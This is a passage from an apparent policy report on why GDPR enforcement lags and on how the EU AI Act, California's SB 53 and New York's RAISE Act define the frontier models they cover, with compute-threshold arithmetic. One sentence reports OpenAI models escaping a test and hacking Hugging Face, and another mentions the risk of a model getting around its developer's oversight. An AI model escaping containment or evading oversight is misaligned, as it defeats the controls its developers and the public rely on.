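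Comparing authorities with one another therefore can't measure a burden they all share, but it can put a limit on it. In Denmark, 61% of long-running cookie banners had a reject option by 2024, so breadth evidently doesn't prevent a country from reaching that level, and it is a poor explanation for the countries at around 26%. Breadth might also hinder some authorities more than others. It may hardly affect an authority that can quickly dismiss trivial complaints, but swamp one that has to investigate them all. In that case, breadth and national rules would together produce the difference between countries.

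Measuring the shared burden of a broad definition requires comparison with a law of different scope. The 1995 directive can't provide that comparison because its definition of personal data was nearly the same as the GDPR's. Enforcement was also poor under the directive, which is equally consistent with breadth and with any other cause that already existed in the 1990s.

### Too many kinds of case

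Lancieri attributes weak enforcement mainly to other causes, but includes "broad applicability" among the features of data protection that put its regulators at risk of chronic underfunding. Antitrust law mostly targets companies with market power, while data protection regulators can face very small cases. Austria's authority fined a kebab shop whose security camera also covered the public street. Spain's authority issued a warning to a secondary school student for posting a video of another minor on Instagram.

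The strongest figure for this argument comes from the same comparison with antitrust. From May 2004 to December 2018, Europe's competition authorities notified one another of 2,525 investigations. The data protection authorities sent about as many cooperation requests, 2,542, in only 18 months, roughly ten times the rate. But the two units are very different, because an antitrust investigation can occupy a team for years, while a cooperation request may be little more than a question to a colleague abroad.

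Evidence that small cases displace serious ones is missing. The kebab shop's fine matters only if the officials who imposed it would otherwise have worked on something worse, and totals of complaints and fines don't show how officials spend their time. Much of the known non-compliance also involves conduct that any sensible data protection law would cover, such as commercial websites tracking visitors and giving them no way to refuse. Taking weather readings and home security cameras out of the law would not make those websites comply, unless the regulator used the time it saved to pursue them.

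### Small budgets and a duty to answer everyone

Officials usually blame a lack of resources. *GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on 70 interviews with staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 member states. An overwhelming majority said the GDPR had greatly increased their workload, and they repeatedly described limited staff and inadequate funding. Several had trouble recruiting lawyers and computer specialists, whom private companies also want. Newer EU laws have added tasks, such as supervising a border system that holds travellers' biometric data, without matching resources.

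Officials have an obvious reason to mention the budget when they explain why they haven't done more. FRA also found gaps in funding and staff in 2010 and 2014, which could mean that the shortage is permanent or that regulators always complain of one. Authorities that did get more money provide better evidence, but it is mixed. The Irish authority grew from 35 to 140 staff between 2016 and 2020, according to Lancieri, and began imposing very large fines in 2021. The Dutch authority's budget, however, grew by 62% without a significant increase in fines, so more money probably helps when a regulator already intends to bring cases.

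Enforcement also depends on how authorities may use their resources. The GDPR obliges them to handle every complaint and to investigate it "to the extent appropriate". Most of the officials FRA interviewed said they lacked the time and staff to respond to every complaint. Many authorities put complaints, some of them petty or repetitive, ahead of their other tasks, and some officials said their authority could not open its own investigations into risky uses of data.

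The Austrian authority tried to limit its workload by accepting no more than two complaints a month from any one person. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the limit in January 2025. People may complain as often as they like, provided that they don't abuse the right, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025). The authority handled 4,030 proceedings in 2023, and its staff had grown from 43 in 2020 to about 60. That is about 67 proceedings per employee, which leaves a little over three days for each in a year of 220 working days, even if employees do nothing else.

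But authorities can handle a complaint without investigating it in depth. Authorities told FRA that they group similar complaints, use templates and send standard replies. The Austrian authority still did work beyond complaints, starting 765 of its 4,030 proceedings, or 19%, on its own initiative. Spain had about 69 complaints per employee in 2022, almost the same load as Austria, yet it issued 1.7 fines per employee, compared with Austria's 0.9.

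The duty to handle complaints is also the main reason a broad definition creates more work for a regulator. A broad definition lets more people complain about more things, but this adds little work if the regulator can decline to pursue cases like the kebab shop. If legislators narrowed the definition but kept the duty, many complaints about banks, employers and landlords would remain.

### One lead authority for the largest companies

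*Deficient by Design?* (Gentile and Lynskey, 2022) divides a cross-border case under the one-stop shop into five steps: deciding what to investigate, establishing the facts, deciding whether they amount to a breach, choosing the sanction, and making sure the company complies with it. Early cases suggest that the lead authority largely controls the first step and the last two.

The first Irish case against Twitter shows how the initial scope of an investigation can limit its outcome. The Irish authority investigated whether Twitter had reported a data breach as required. Several other authorities thought Twitter had also broken other rules, including those on data security. But by the time they saw the draft decision, the file contained too little about those rules for the European Data Protection Board to rule on them. German regulators suggested a fine of €7.3 million to €22 million, and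 Ireland imposed €450,000. The Board was more assertive in the later WhatsApp case, where the fine rose fourfold.

A lead authority may also be able to avoid involving the other authorities by settling a complaint before it writes a draft, though Gentile and Lynskey doubt that the law allows this. They also point to a problem with incentives. Taxpayers in Luxembourg pay to supervise companies whose users live mostly elsewhere, and one may wonder why they should pay for the benefit of people in Sweden or Slovakia.

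France provides good evidence that the lead-authority procedure affects enforcement. Its regulator penalised Google under the separate ePrivacy rules on cookies, which have no lead authority, and France's highest administrative court approved. The same regulator could therefore act on a similar subject, against one of the same companies, without waiting for its Irish counterpart. France used the same rules to impose the penalties that preceded the improvement in other companies' cookie banners.

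But the one-stop shop can't explain much of the low overall rate of sanctions. Lead authorities had issued only about 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023, while authorities as a whole had received more than half a million complaints. Gentile and Lynskey conclude that many of the shortcomings come from how the authorities and the Board use the procedure rather than from its design. In the Twitter case, for instance, the Board could have demanded further investigation.

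### Companies that know more than their regulator

Lancieri illustrates the information problem with a pub that sells a customer's name and phone number to a marketing agency, which sells the number to a call centre. The call centre then sends the customer an unwanted text message. If the customer complains, the regulator has to trace the number back through several businesses, all of which profit from the trade and do not want to help.

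Antitrust regulators also deal with secretive companies, but the law gives them ways to get information. Companies have to report mergers, and members of a cartel can get lenient treatment by confessing. Lancieri says that the GDPR has no comparable device. That overlooks the duty to report data breaches, such as the theft of a laptop, although a company is unlikely to report that it sells phone numbers. In an American survey of corporate fraud that Lancieri cites, regulators exposed only 20% of the wrongdoing, while employees, journalists, analysts and others exposed the rest. European officials told FRA that in many member states companies don't have to cooperate with an investigation.

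Lancieri argues that market power makes this worse. A dominant company can design its services so that outsiders struggle to understand them, and can afford to contest every stage of a case. It may also influence the government that funds its regulator. The digital sector accounted for 13% of Ireland's GDP and 26% of its exports, according to an Irish business federation. Ireland therefore has a motive to be lenient, but that doesn't prove anyone acted on it.

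Secrecy can't explain why companies go unpunished for breaches that everyone can see, such as a cookie banner with no reject option. Market power can't explain why small websites go unpunished either, and the most powerful companies have received nearly all the largest fines. This explanation works best for hidden uses of data and the length of the biggest cases.

### Regulators that prefer not to punish

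The campaigners at noyb think the authorities mostly don't want to act. They count 1,819 fines in 140,106 proceedings across Europe in 2022, and 55 fines in Austria's 4,030 proceedings in 2023. They accuse the Austrian authority of looking for ways to close cases. It often threatens to drop a complaint unless the complainant objects within two weeks of the company's latest statement, and it closes cases when a company finally complies, even after years of dispute. Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide, but three years is not unusual for a case about an illegal cookie banner. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, argues that people would have less to complain about if the authority punished breaches consistently. The overload model leads to the same prediction, at least if the authority gets past the tipping point.

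A low fine rate could mean that a regulator is unwilling to act or that it is overworked. Closing a case once the company has complied is also a reasonable way to save time, though companies learn from it that they can wait to comply. The privacy group noyb also has a stake in the matter, since it is the complainant in hundreds of cases.

Better evidence comes from cases that a lack of capacity can't explain. One is the Dutch budget, and another is the series of disputes in which the Board overruled Ireland because other authorities wanted tougher action. By then Irish officials had finished most of the work, and proposing a larger fine would have taken no extra staff, though defending it in court might have, since a company has more reason to appeal against a large fine. So at least some authorities have been more lenient than they had to be. It is much harder to establish whether they feared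 litigation, were under pressure from ministers or sincerely believed in persuasion, and each reason would need a different remedy.

### Penalties under narrower laws

If breadth were the main problem, we would expect regulators with narrower laws to punish a larger share of the organisations they supervise. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is narrower than the GDPR and covers hospitals, doctors' practices, health insurers and the businesses that handle health data for them. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) compares penalties under the two laws. In its figures, the penalty rate was higher under the GDPR.

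The result depends heavily on what one counts. Their GDPR figure uses an online database of fines, which contains about a quarter of the fines that noyb reports for the same year. Their total of "EU" companies includes Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia, where the GDPR is not national law. And their total for HIPAA is a rough estimate that consists mostly of outside contractors. The second and fourth rows below show what happens with other choices:

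| Basis of the 2022 rate | Penalties | Organisations | Penalties per 10,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as Park and Hastings calculate it | 493 | 36.7 million | 0.13 |
| GDPR, with noyb's count of fines and without the three countries | 1,819 | 32.6 million | 0.56 |
| HIPAA, as Park and Hastings calculate it | 22 | 2.5 to 3 million | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| HIPAA, without contractors | 22 | about 460,000 | 0.48 |

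The GDPR's rate ranges from slightly above HIPAA's to about eight times as high, or falls well below it if one combines the first row with the last. There were only 13 HIPAA penalties in 2023, which lowers HIPAA's rate to between 0.04 and 0.05 on the original method. None of this is evidence that a law confined to one sector automatically leads to frequent punishment.

Park and Hastings also convert these rates into estimates of compliance, 87% for the GDPR and 92% for HIPAA, by treating fewer penalties as a sign of more compliance. Those estimates are not usable, because a law whose regulator never fined anyone would score 100%. With noyb's count of fines, the same formula gives the GDPR a score of about 50%, although no company has changed its behaviour.

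Their figures for PCI DSS, the card industry's own security standard, are more informative because they come from a survey of compliance. The standard covers only payment card data, yet only 32.4% of organisations fully complied in 2022. The bank that processes a merchant's card payments usually enforces the standard, and it may lose customers if it punishes them too severely. A narrow scope evidently doesn't make up for an enforcer with a reason to be lenient.

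### Laws with a short list of companies

Two newer EU laws are a closer comparison because they apply to many of the same companies as the largest GDPR cases. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to keep digital markets open to competitors. Its main duties apply only to "gatekeepers". By the end of 2025, the European Commission had designated seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other risks online. It covers online intermediaries of all sizes, but its heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated 19 of these in April 2023 and had about two dozen on its list by the end of 2025.

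| Law | First fines on large platforms | Time from opening the case | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million (April 2025) | 13 months | 10% |
| DSA | X, €120 million (December 2025) | Nearly 24 months | 6% |
| GDPR, cases led by Ireland | Twitter, €450,000 (December 2020) | Almost two years | 4% |

The Commission began enforcing the DMA quickly. It opened five investigations in March 2024, less than three weeks after the gatekeepers' duties took effect. Thirteen months later it had fined Apple and Meta and closed another case after Apple changed how iPhone users choose a browser, while two cases against Google were still open. Enforcement of the DSA has been slower. By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened about a dozen formal proceedings and imposed one fine, on X, for only some of the suspected breaches.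 One DSA case did produce a result in under four months, when TikTok agreed to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU.

Meta's advertising allows an even closer comparison. noyb complained in May 2018 that Meta had no valid legal basis for using people's data to personalise advertisements, and Ireland announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. The DMA case against Meta took 13 months and concerned a related question, whether people who refused to let the company combine their data had a fair alternative to paying. The comparison makes the DMA look somewhat faster than it was, because courts and regulators had already spent years arguing about Meta's use of data for advertising, and because the 13 months are counted from the opening of an investigation rather than from a complaint.

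The narrower laws have not brought heavier fines. Apple's and Meta's fines under these laws were less than 0.2% of each company's worldwide revenue, while Ireland's largest fine on Meta was about 1%. A lower fine may be reasonable for a first offence under a new law, but the narrower laws' higher maximum fines have so far made little difference.

Other things changed besides scope. The Commission enforces these duties itself, so there is no lead authority for the others to overrule. The DMA lets it set aside tips from outsiders when it has higher priorities. Gatekeepers have to report on how they comply, which slightly reduces their information advantage, and the DSA allows the Commission to charge the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them. Any or all of these differences could explain why the DMA cases were faster. The DSA shares most of them, yet its first fine took as long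 as Ireland's Twitter case, so a short list of companies doesn't guarantee speed.

A short list of regulated companies can also make enforcement more political. The White House called the fines of April 2025 "economic extortion". Fining 2,000 shops, websites and hospitals a year is unlikely to start a trade dispute.

### A remedy that leaves the definition alone

The EU has chosen to fix the GDPR's procedure first. The European Parliament and Council's regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) keeps all the GDPR's definitions and changes how authorities handle cross-border cases, but not purely domestic ones. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *GDPR Procedural Regulation*.

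The new rules directly address the problem in the Twitter case. The lead authority normally has to send the other authorities a summary of the facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of the investigation within three months of confirming that it is in charge. If they can't agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the Board decides it before the investigation goes further. The lead authority has 15 months to produce a draft decision, which it can extend once by up to 12 months in exceptionally complex cases. Simple cases have a 12-month limit and skip several steps.

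The deadlines are less strict than they look because a late decision remains valid. A company therefore can't escape a fine because the regulator was slow. That is sensible, but it leaves others to press the regulator to act on time. Complainants can cite a missed deadline when they sue an authority for inaction. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act can take provisional measures in its own country.

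The European Parliament and Council's regulation requires every cross-border complaint to lead to a decision that the complainant can challenge in court, which confirms the duty that many officials find burdensome. But it lets an authority close a complaint about a person's data rights early if the company has ended the breach and the complainant doesn't object within four weeks. The regulation gives the authorities no extra money.

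It will also test the rival explanations better than anything has since 2018. The same officials will apply the same definition to cross-border cases under new rules and to domestic cases under old ones. If cross-border cases become much faster and domestic ones don't, procedure was a large part of the delay. If only the well-staffed authorities meet the deadlines, capacity matters more. If drafts arrive on time but the Board still has to make them tougher, the remaining problem is willingness. If nothing improves, breadth will remain a possible explanation, along with the companies' information advantage and legal resources.

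An authority might meet the new deadlines by taking staff away from domestic cases, which would make the reform look more successful than it was. Each year, the Board will have to publish the number of cross-border cases opened and concluded, their average duration, and the number and size of fines. The average for concluded cases will be misleadingly short at first, because only the quick ones will have finished. Allowing for the time it takes to settle which authority leads, the first ordinary drafts are due in about September 2028 and the first extended ones a year later. If the EU also changes the definition of personal data in the meantime, it will be harder to tell which change caused which effects.

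### How much each cause explains

The causes look very different depending on which part of the record one wants to explain. These grades are judgements, and the ones for breadth are the least certain:

| Cause | Few sanctions overall | Differences between countries | Slow cases against large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the definition | Moderate, mostly through complaints | None by itself | Small |
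| Budgets and staff | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Duty to handle every complaint | Large | Small to moderate | Small |
| One-stop shop | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Information advantage and market power | Moderate, mainly for hidden breaches | Small | Large |
| Unwilling regulators | Moderate | Large | Moderate |

The case against the one-stop shop is the strongest, because the Twitter file shows step by step how it went wrong and France did better by avoiding it. The evidence of unwillingness to enforce is nearly as strong for the Netherlands and Ireland, but it would be unfair to extend that charge to all 27 countries based on a fine rate. There is plenty of evidence of a lack of resources, but most of it comes from people who want more resources.

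Broad definitions probably lower enforcement somewhat everywhere, because authorities have to answer complaints about so many kinds of conduct, but nobody has measured by how much. On the present evidence, letting authorities decline trivial complaints would restore much of the lost enforcement without removing anyone's data from the law's protection.

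## How frontier AI laws define the models and companies they cover

The GDPR puts much the same duties on nearly everyone who handles personal data. The EU's AI Act starts with a definition almost as broad, but its heaviest duties on model developers apply only to a small group of the models it covers. The frontier AI laws of California and New York have no broader tier and cover only models near the frontier.

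### Three layers in the EU

The broadest term in the AI Act is "AI system". Article 3 defines it as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers chatbots, spam filters and software that ranks job applicants. The definition is also vague, because it relies on the word "infers" to distinguish AI from ordinary software. A spreadsheet that adds up a column does not infer anything in this sense, but it is less obvious whether a program that fits a curve to last year's sales does.

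Under the Act, being classified as an AI system has few consequences by itself. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, imposes heavy duties on others, such as hiring, and barely regulates most of the rest. Purtova and Lynskey wanted a similar approach to data protection, with a broad definition and duties that depend on the situation.

The middle layer concerns models, the trained cores of products such as chatbots. A general-purpose AI model must show significant generality, perform a wide range of tasks competently, and fit into a variety of other systems. These are all matters of degree, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add a numerical threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn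 text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The threshold is only an indication, and a model above it that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose.

The EU AI Act's guidelines set a low threshold for which models the Act covers. PPC Land reports that the guidelines cite eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. Models of that size can run on a laptop. Their providers have to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and keep technical documentation, although the Act waives most of the documentation requirements for free and open-source models.

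The innermost layer is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models at the time. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. As Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

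A compute threshold gives a vague capability test a clear starting point, and officials can then add or exempt models. The restaurant in Schauer's example could not easily use its "no dogs" sign to throw out a bear, but the AI Act expressly lets the Commission cover models below the threshold. A company whose model is below 10^25 floating-point operations therefore can't be certain that it will stay out of the top layer.

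### Two tests in California and New York

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The text, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets one test based on training compute and another based on revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two tests in almost the same words.

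A foundation model, like the EU's general-purpose model, has to be general and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. That is vague in theory, but Lanius's distinction between possible and actual borderline cases matters here. Few developers spend enough to reach 10^26 operations on something that might or might not be general. (A huge model for driving cars could be an exception.)

The duties depend on how many of the tests a developer meets:

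| Duty | Developer that meets only the compute test | Developer that meets both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new model it releases | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The same |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and also about its own safety framework |
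| Published safety framework that it must follow | No | Yes |
| Summaries for the state of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Registration with the state and a share of the running costs | No | New York only |

Both tests refer to facts that a developer knows or can estimate. Another important trigger is vaguer: a developer also needs a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an old model. Neither law explains how much modification is substantial. Instead, large developers have to describe in their frameworks how they decide. This is a clever way to give a vague term a definite meaning, although it lets the companies choose that meaning.

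Legislators narrowed both laws before they took their present form. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), changes made to address opposition to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. A year earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, objecting that it applied strict standards based on size without adequately considering whether the systems were used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

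New York's Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum complaining that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 dealt with the act's breadth more than its vagueness. They removed a $100 million floor for the cost of computing and a clause covering distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a revenue test replaced the old compute-based definition of a large developer, which reduced the number of companies with the heavier duties but left the core duties largely intact. The revenue test is also easier to apply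 because companies already calculate their revenue.

### How the definitions could change

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, through a delegated act. California's legislators planned to let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but they dropped that plan. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass any change.

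SB 53 also lists what the department should consider, which makes it one of the few statutes that order officials to keep their definitions clear. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify whether a developer is covered. These criteria are close to Diver's "transparency" and "accessibility".

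Companies and researchers are already debating the next changes. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The auditing laws California enacted in September 2026 concern who may audit AI companies, not which models count as frontier. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

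Congress could override state AI laws such as SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do this, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would as well. Neither has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow. Even if federal law displaces some or all of SB 53, its definition might well survive, because Illinois has copied the 10^26 threshold and Maldonado finds it in a federal draft too.

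### What the compute lines mean in practice

Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words that it learns from. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

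A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is 63 times the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but below its threshold for systemic risk. The provider has to document the model in the EU and has no duties under the California or New York law. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but the two state laws would not cover it, because its training compute is only 36% of their threshold.

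The formula also gives the size at which a model with 15 trillion training tokens reaches each line. The costs below assume that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, so they are only rough:

| Line | Parameters needed | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (general-purpose model, EU) | 1.1 billion | $140,000 |
| 10^25 (presumed systemic risk, EU) | 111 billion | $14 million |
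| 10^26 (frontier model, California and New York) | 1.1 trillion | $140 million |

A model's total number of parameters can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token needs 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. It is below the EU's systemic-risk line, even though it has more total parameters than the 400-billion-parameter model that is above it.

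Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a model's compute total also includes training after the first run, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used a further 6.4 × 10^25 operations on this, the model would reach the state threshold with no added parameters. According to PPC Land, the EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. Neither state law mentions artificial data, so the same model could have different official totals in the EU and California.

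### How many models and companies are above the lines

As of about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It estimated the compute for some of them from benchmark results because the developers had not published enough details to calculate it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

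Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. From past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections cover only notable models, and Epoch AI expects the true totals to be higher.

Counting companies gives a better measure than counting models of how many organisations a state regulator has to watch, because one developer can release several models a year. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. That estimate is not very firm, because Brookings also says that no model had yet passed the 10^26 threshold, which contradicts Epoch AI. The disagreement is understandable, since few companies have publicly disclosed crossing the threshold, according to JD Supra. Outsiders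 therefore have to guess whether the law covers a developer, though the developer itself may know.

It should soon be easier to tell which companies New York's law covers. Large frontier developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the amended RAISE Act requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed.

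Nobody keeps a comparable list of GDPR controllers, so any comparison is rough. Park and Hastings's figures, corrected for three countries outside the EU, give 32.6 million companies, and nearly all of those must hold data about staff, customers or suppliers. The GDPR therefore covers around four million companies for each one covered by SB 53, before counting charities, public bodies and people with cameras over their front doors. A regulator that could handle only eight cases a year could still open one against every large frontier developer. The number of covered companies is therefore unlikely to overload enforcement of the state laws, even if the number of models grows as fast as Epoch AI projects.

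The EU's top tier could become more of a burden for the AI Office, because providers can contest each model's status separately. If 200 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and providers tried to rebut the presumption for a quarter of them, the Office would have to settle 50 disputes about scope in addition to assessing whether providers' safety measures are adequate.

### Four hard cases

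Most models are plainly inside or outside these laws. The table shows four situations that are harder to classify:

| Situation | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company fine-tunes another company's model | Covers the company if it changes the model significantly | Unclear if the model is above 10^26 | Unclear if the model is above 10^26 | Vagueness |
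| A capable model below the compute line | Systemic-risk duties possible | Outside | Outside | Vagueness in the EU, too little breadth in the states |
| A model used only inside its developer | Often outside, but unclear | Inside above 10^26 | Inside above 10^26, given a link to New York | Mainly vagueness in the EU |
| A university project | Possibly inside above 10^23 | Inside above 10^26 | Mostly exempt | Breadth and vagueness in the EU |

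Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. If a hospital group trained the 400-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of medical text, it would use 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. Under the EU guidelines, the group would normally become the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original compute, which would take about 5 trillion tokens. Even then, its duties would cover only the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

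Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the one-third rule as an "indicative criterion". The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports must be assessed case by case. A small amount of fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals to help with weapons could greatly change its risk while falling far below the one-third threshold. The threshold is therefore of little help in identifying the modifications that matter most for safety.

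A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took. Slaughter and May explain that, if the original is a model with systemic risk, the company can then use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as its threshold. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the actual training compute is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that doesn't know the original figure therefore reaches its threshold with little more than a quarter of the compute, so a developer that withholds the figure makes the rule stricter for companies that fine-tune its model.

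The state laws are less clear about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model is covered. They require that a frontier developer has "used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification for a frontier model, but that specification counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning of "a preceding foundation model". If only the company's own computing power counts, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model is a frontier developer. If the original training counts too, a bank with revenue above $500 million that spends a few thousand dollars adapting an openly available frontier model could have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

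The first reading seems better. California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a bank that has spent a few thousand dollars has not "used" 10^26 operations in any ordinary sense. However, under SB 53, courts must construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. Because the wording is vague, the law could cover about eight companies or perhaps thousands, depending on the reading.

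The better reading also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another improves it with 3 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but neither company has used that much, so the model may have no frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would normally count as the provider of a new model because it used more than a third of the original compute.

The state laws do not cover a model below the 10^26 threshold, however capable it is. Sexton (2026) points out in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that neither state has the EU's power to designate a model based on its capabilities. Capable models below the threshold are a practical concern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although its developer had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model.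 If a model well below 10^26 turned out to be dangerous, the state laws would be under-inclusive even though they are not vague. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

The EU's rules can cover such a model, but it is harder to predict when they will. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model may match them at coding but not at biology. Distillation can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, because the EU counts the compute used to generate training data. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters wrote two trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this would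 add 4 × 10^24 operations and raise the EU's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

The states have the clearer rules for models that never leave the company. SB 53 applies once someone starts to train a frontier model, whether or not it is ever for sale. A large developer's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The company also has to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. It needs a transparency report only when it makes the model available to outsiders, and giving testers access doesn't count. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act is much the same, except that it covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that a company trained in Texas and used only in California.

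The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on whether a company places a model on the EU market. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Sexton notes that AI wrote nearly all the code for two recent products from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company keeps its best model private but uses it to write the software it sells, one could argue either way about whether that use is "essential", and the answer may determine how the Act treats the model.

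A university is unlikely to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, which would cost well over $100 million. SB 53 has no exemption for a university that did, and a rich private university could easily have enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. The Act does plan for a public computing cluster to support research, preferably within the University of California. New York exempts its own accredited universities when they do academic research, as well as its public research computing consortium, Empire AI. The exemption apparently would not cover a company that trained a model jointly with a New York university, or a university in another state whose model operated in New York.

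An ordinary research group could reach the EU's lowest compute threshold, 10^23 floating-point operations. With a computing budget of $140,000, a team could train a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and put it online for anyone to use. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research, but this exemption is vague because it is unclear whether "sole purpose" still fits once businesses download the model. The threshold raises a separate question of breadth. Covering this team would be plainly over-inclusive if the purpose were to prevent catastrophes, but the duties at this threshold concern copyright and documentation, and a small model can copy a novelist's work as well as a large one can. If the team releases its model under a suitable open-source licence, its main duties will be to adopt a copyright policy and publish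 a summary of the training data.

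## Compute, capability and company size as triggers for duties

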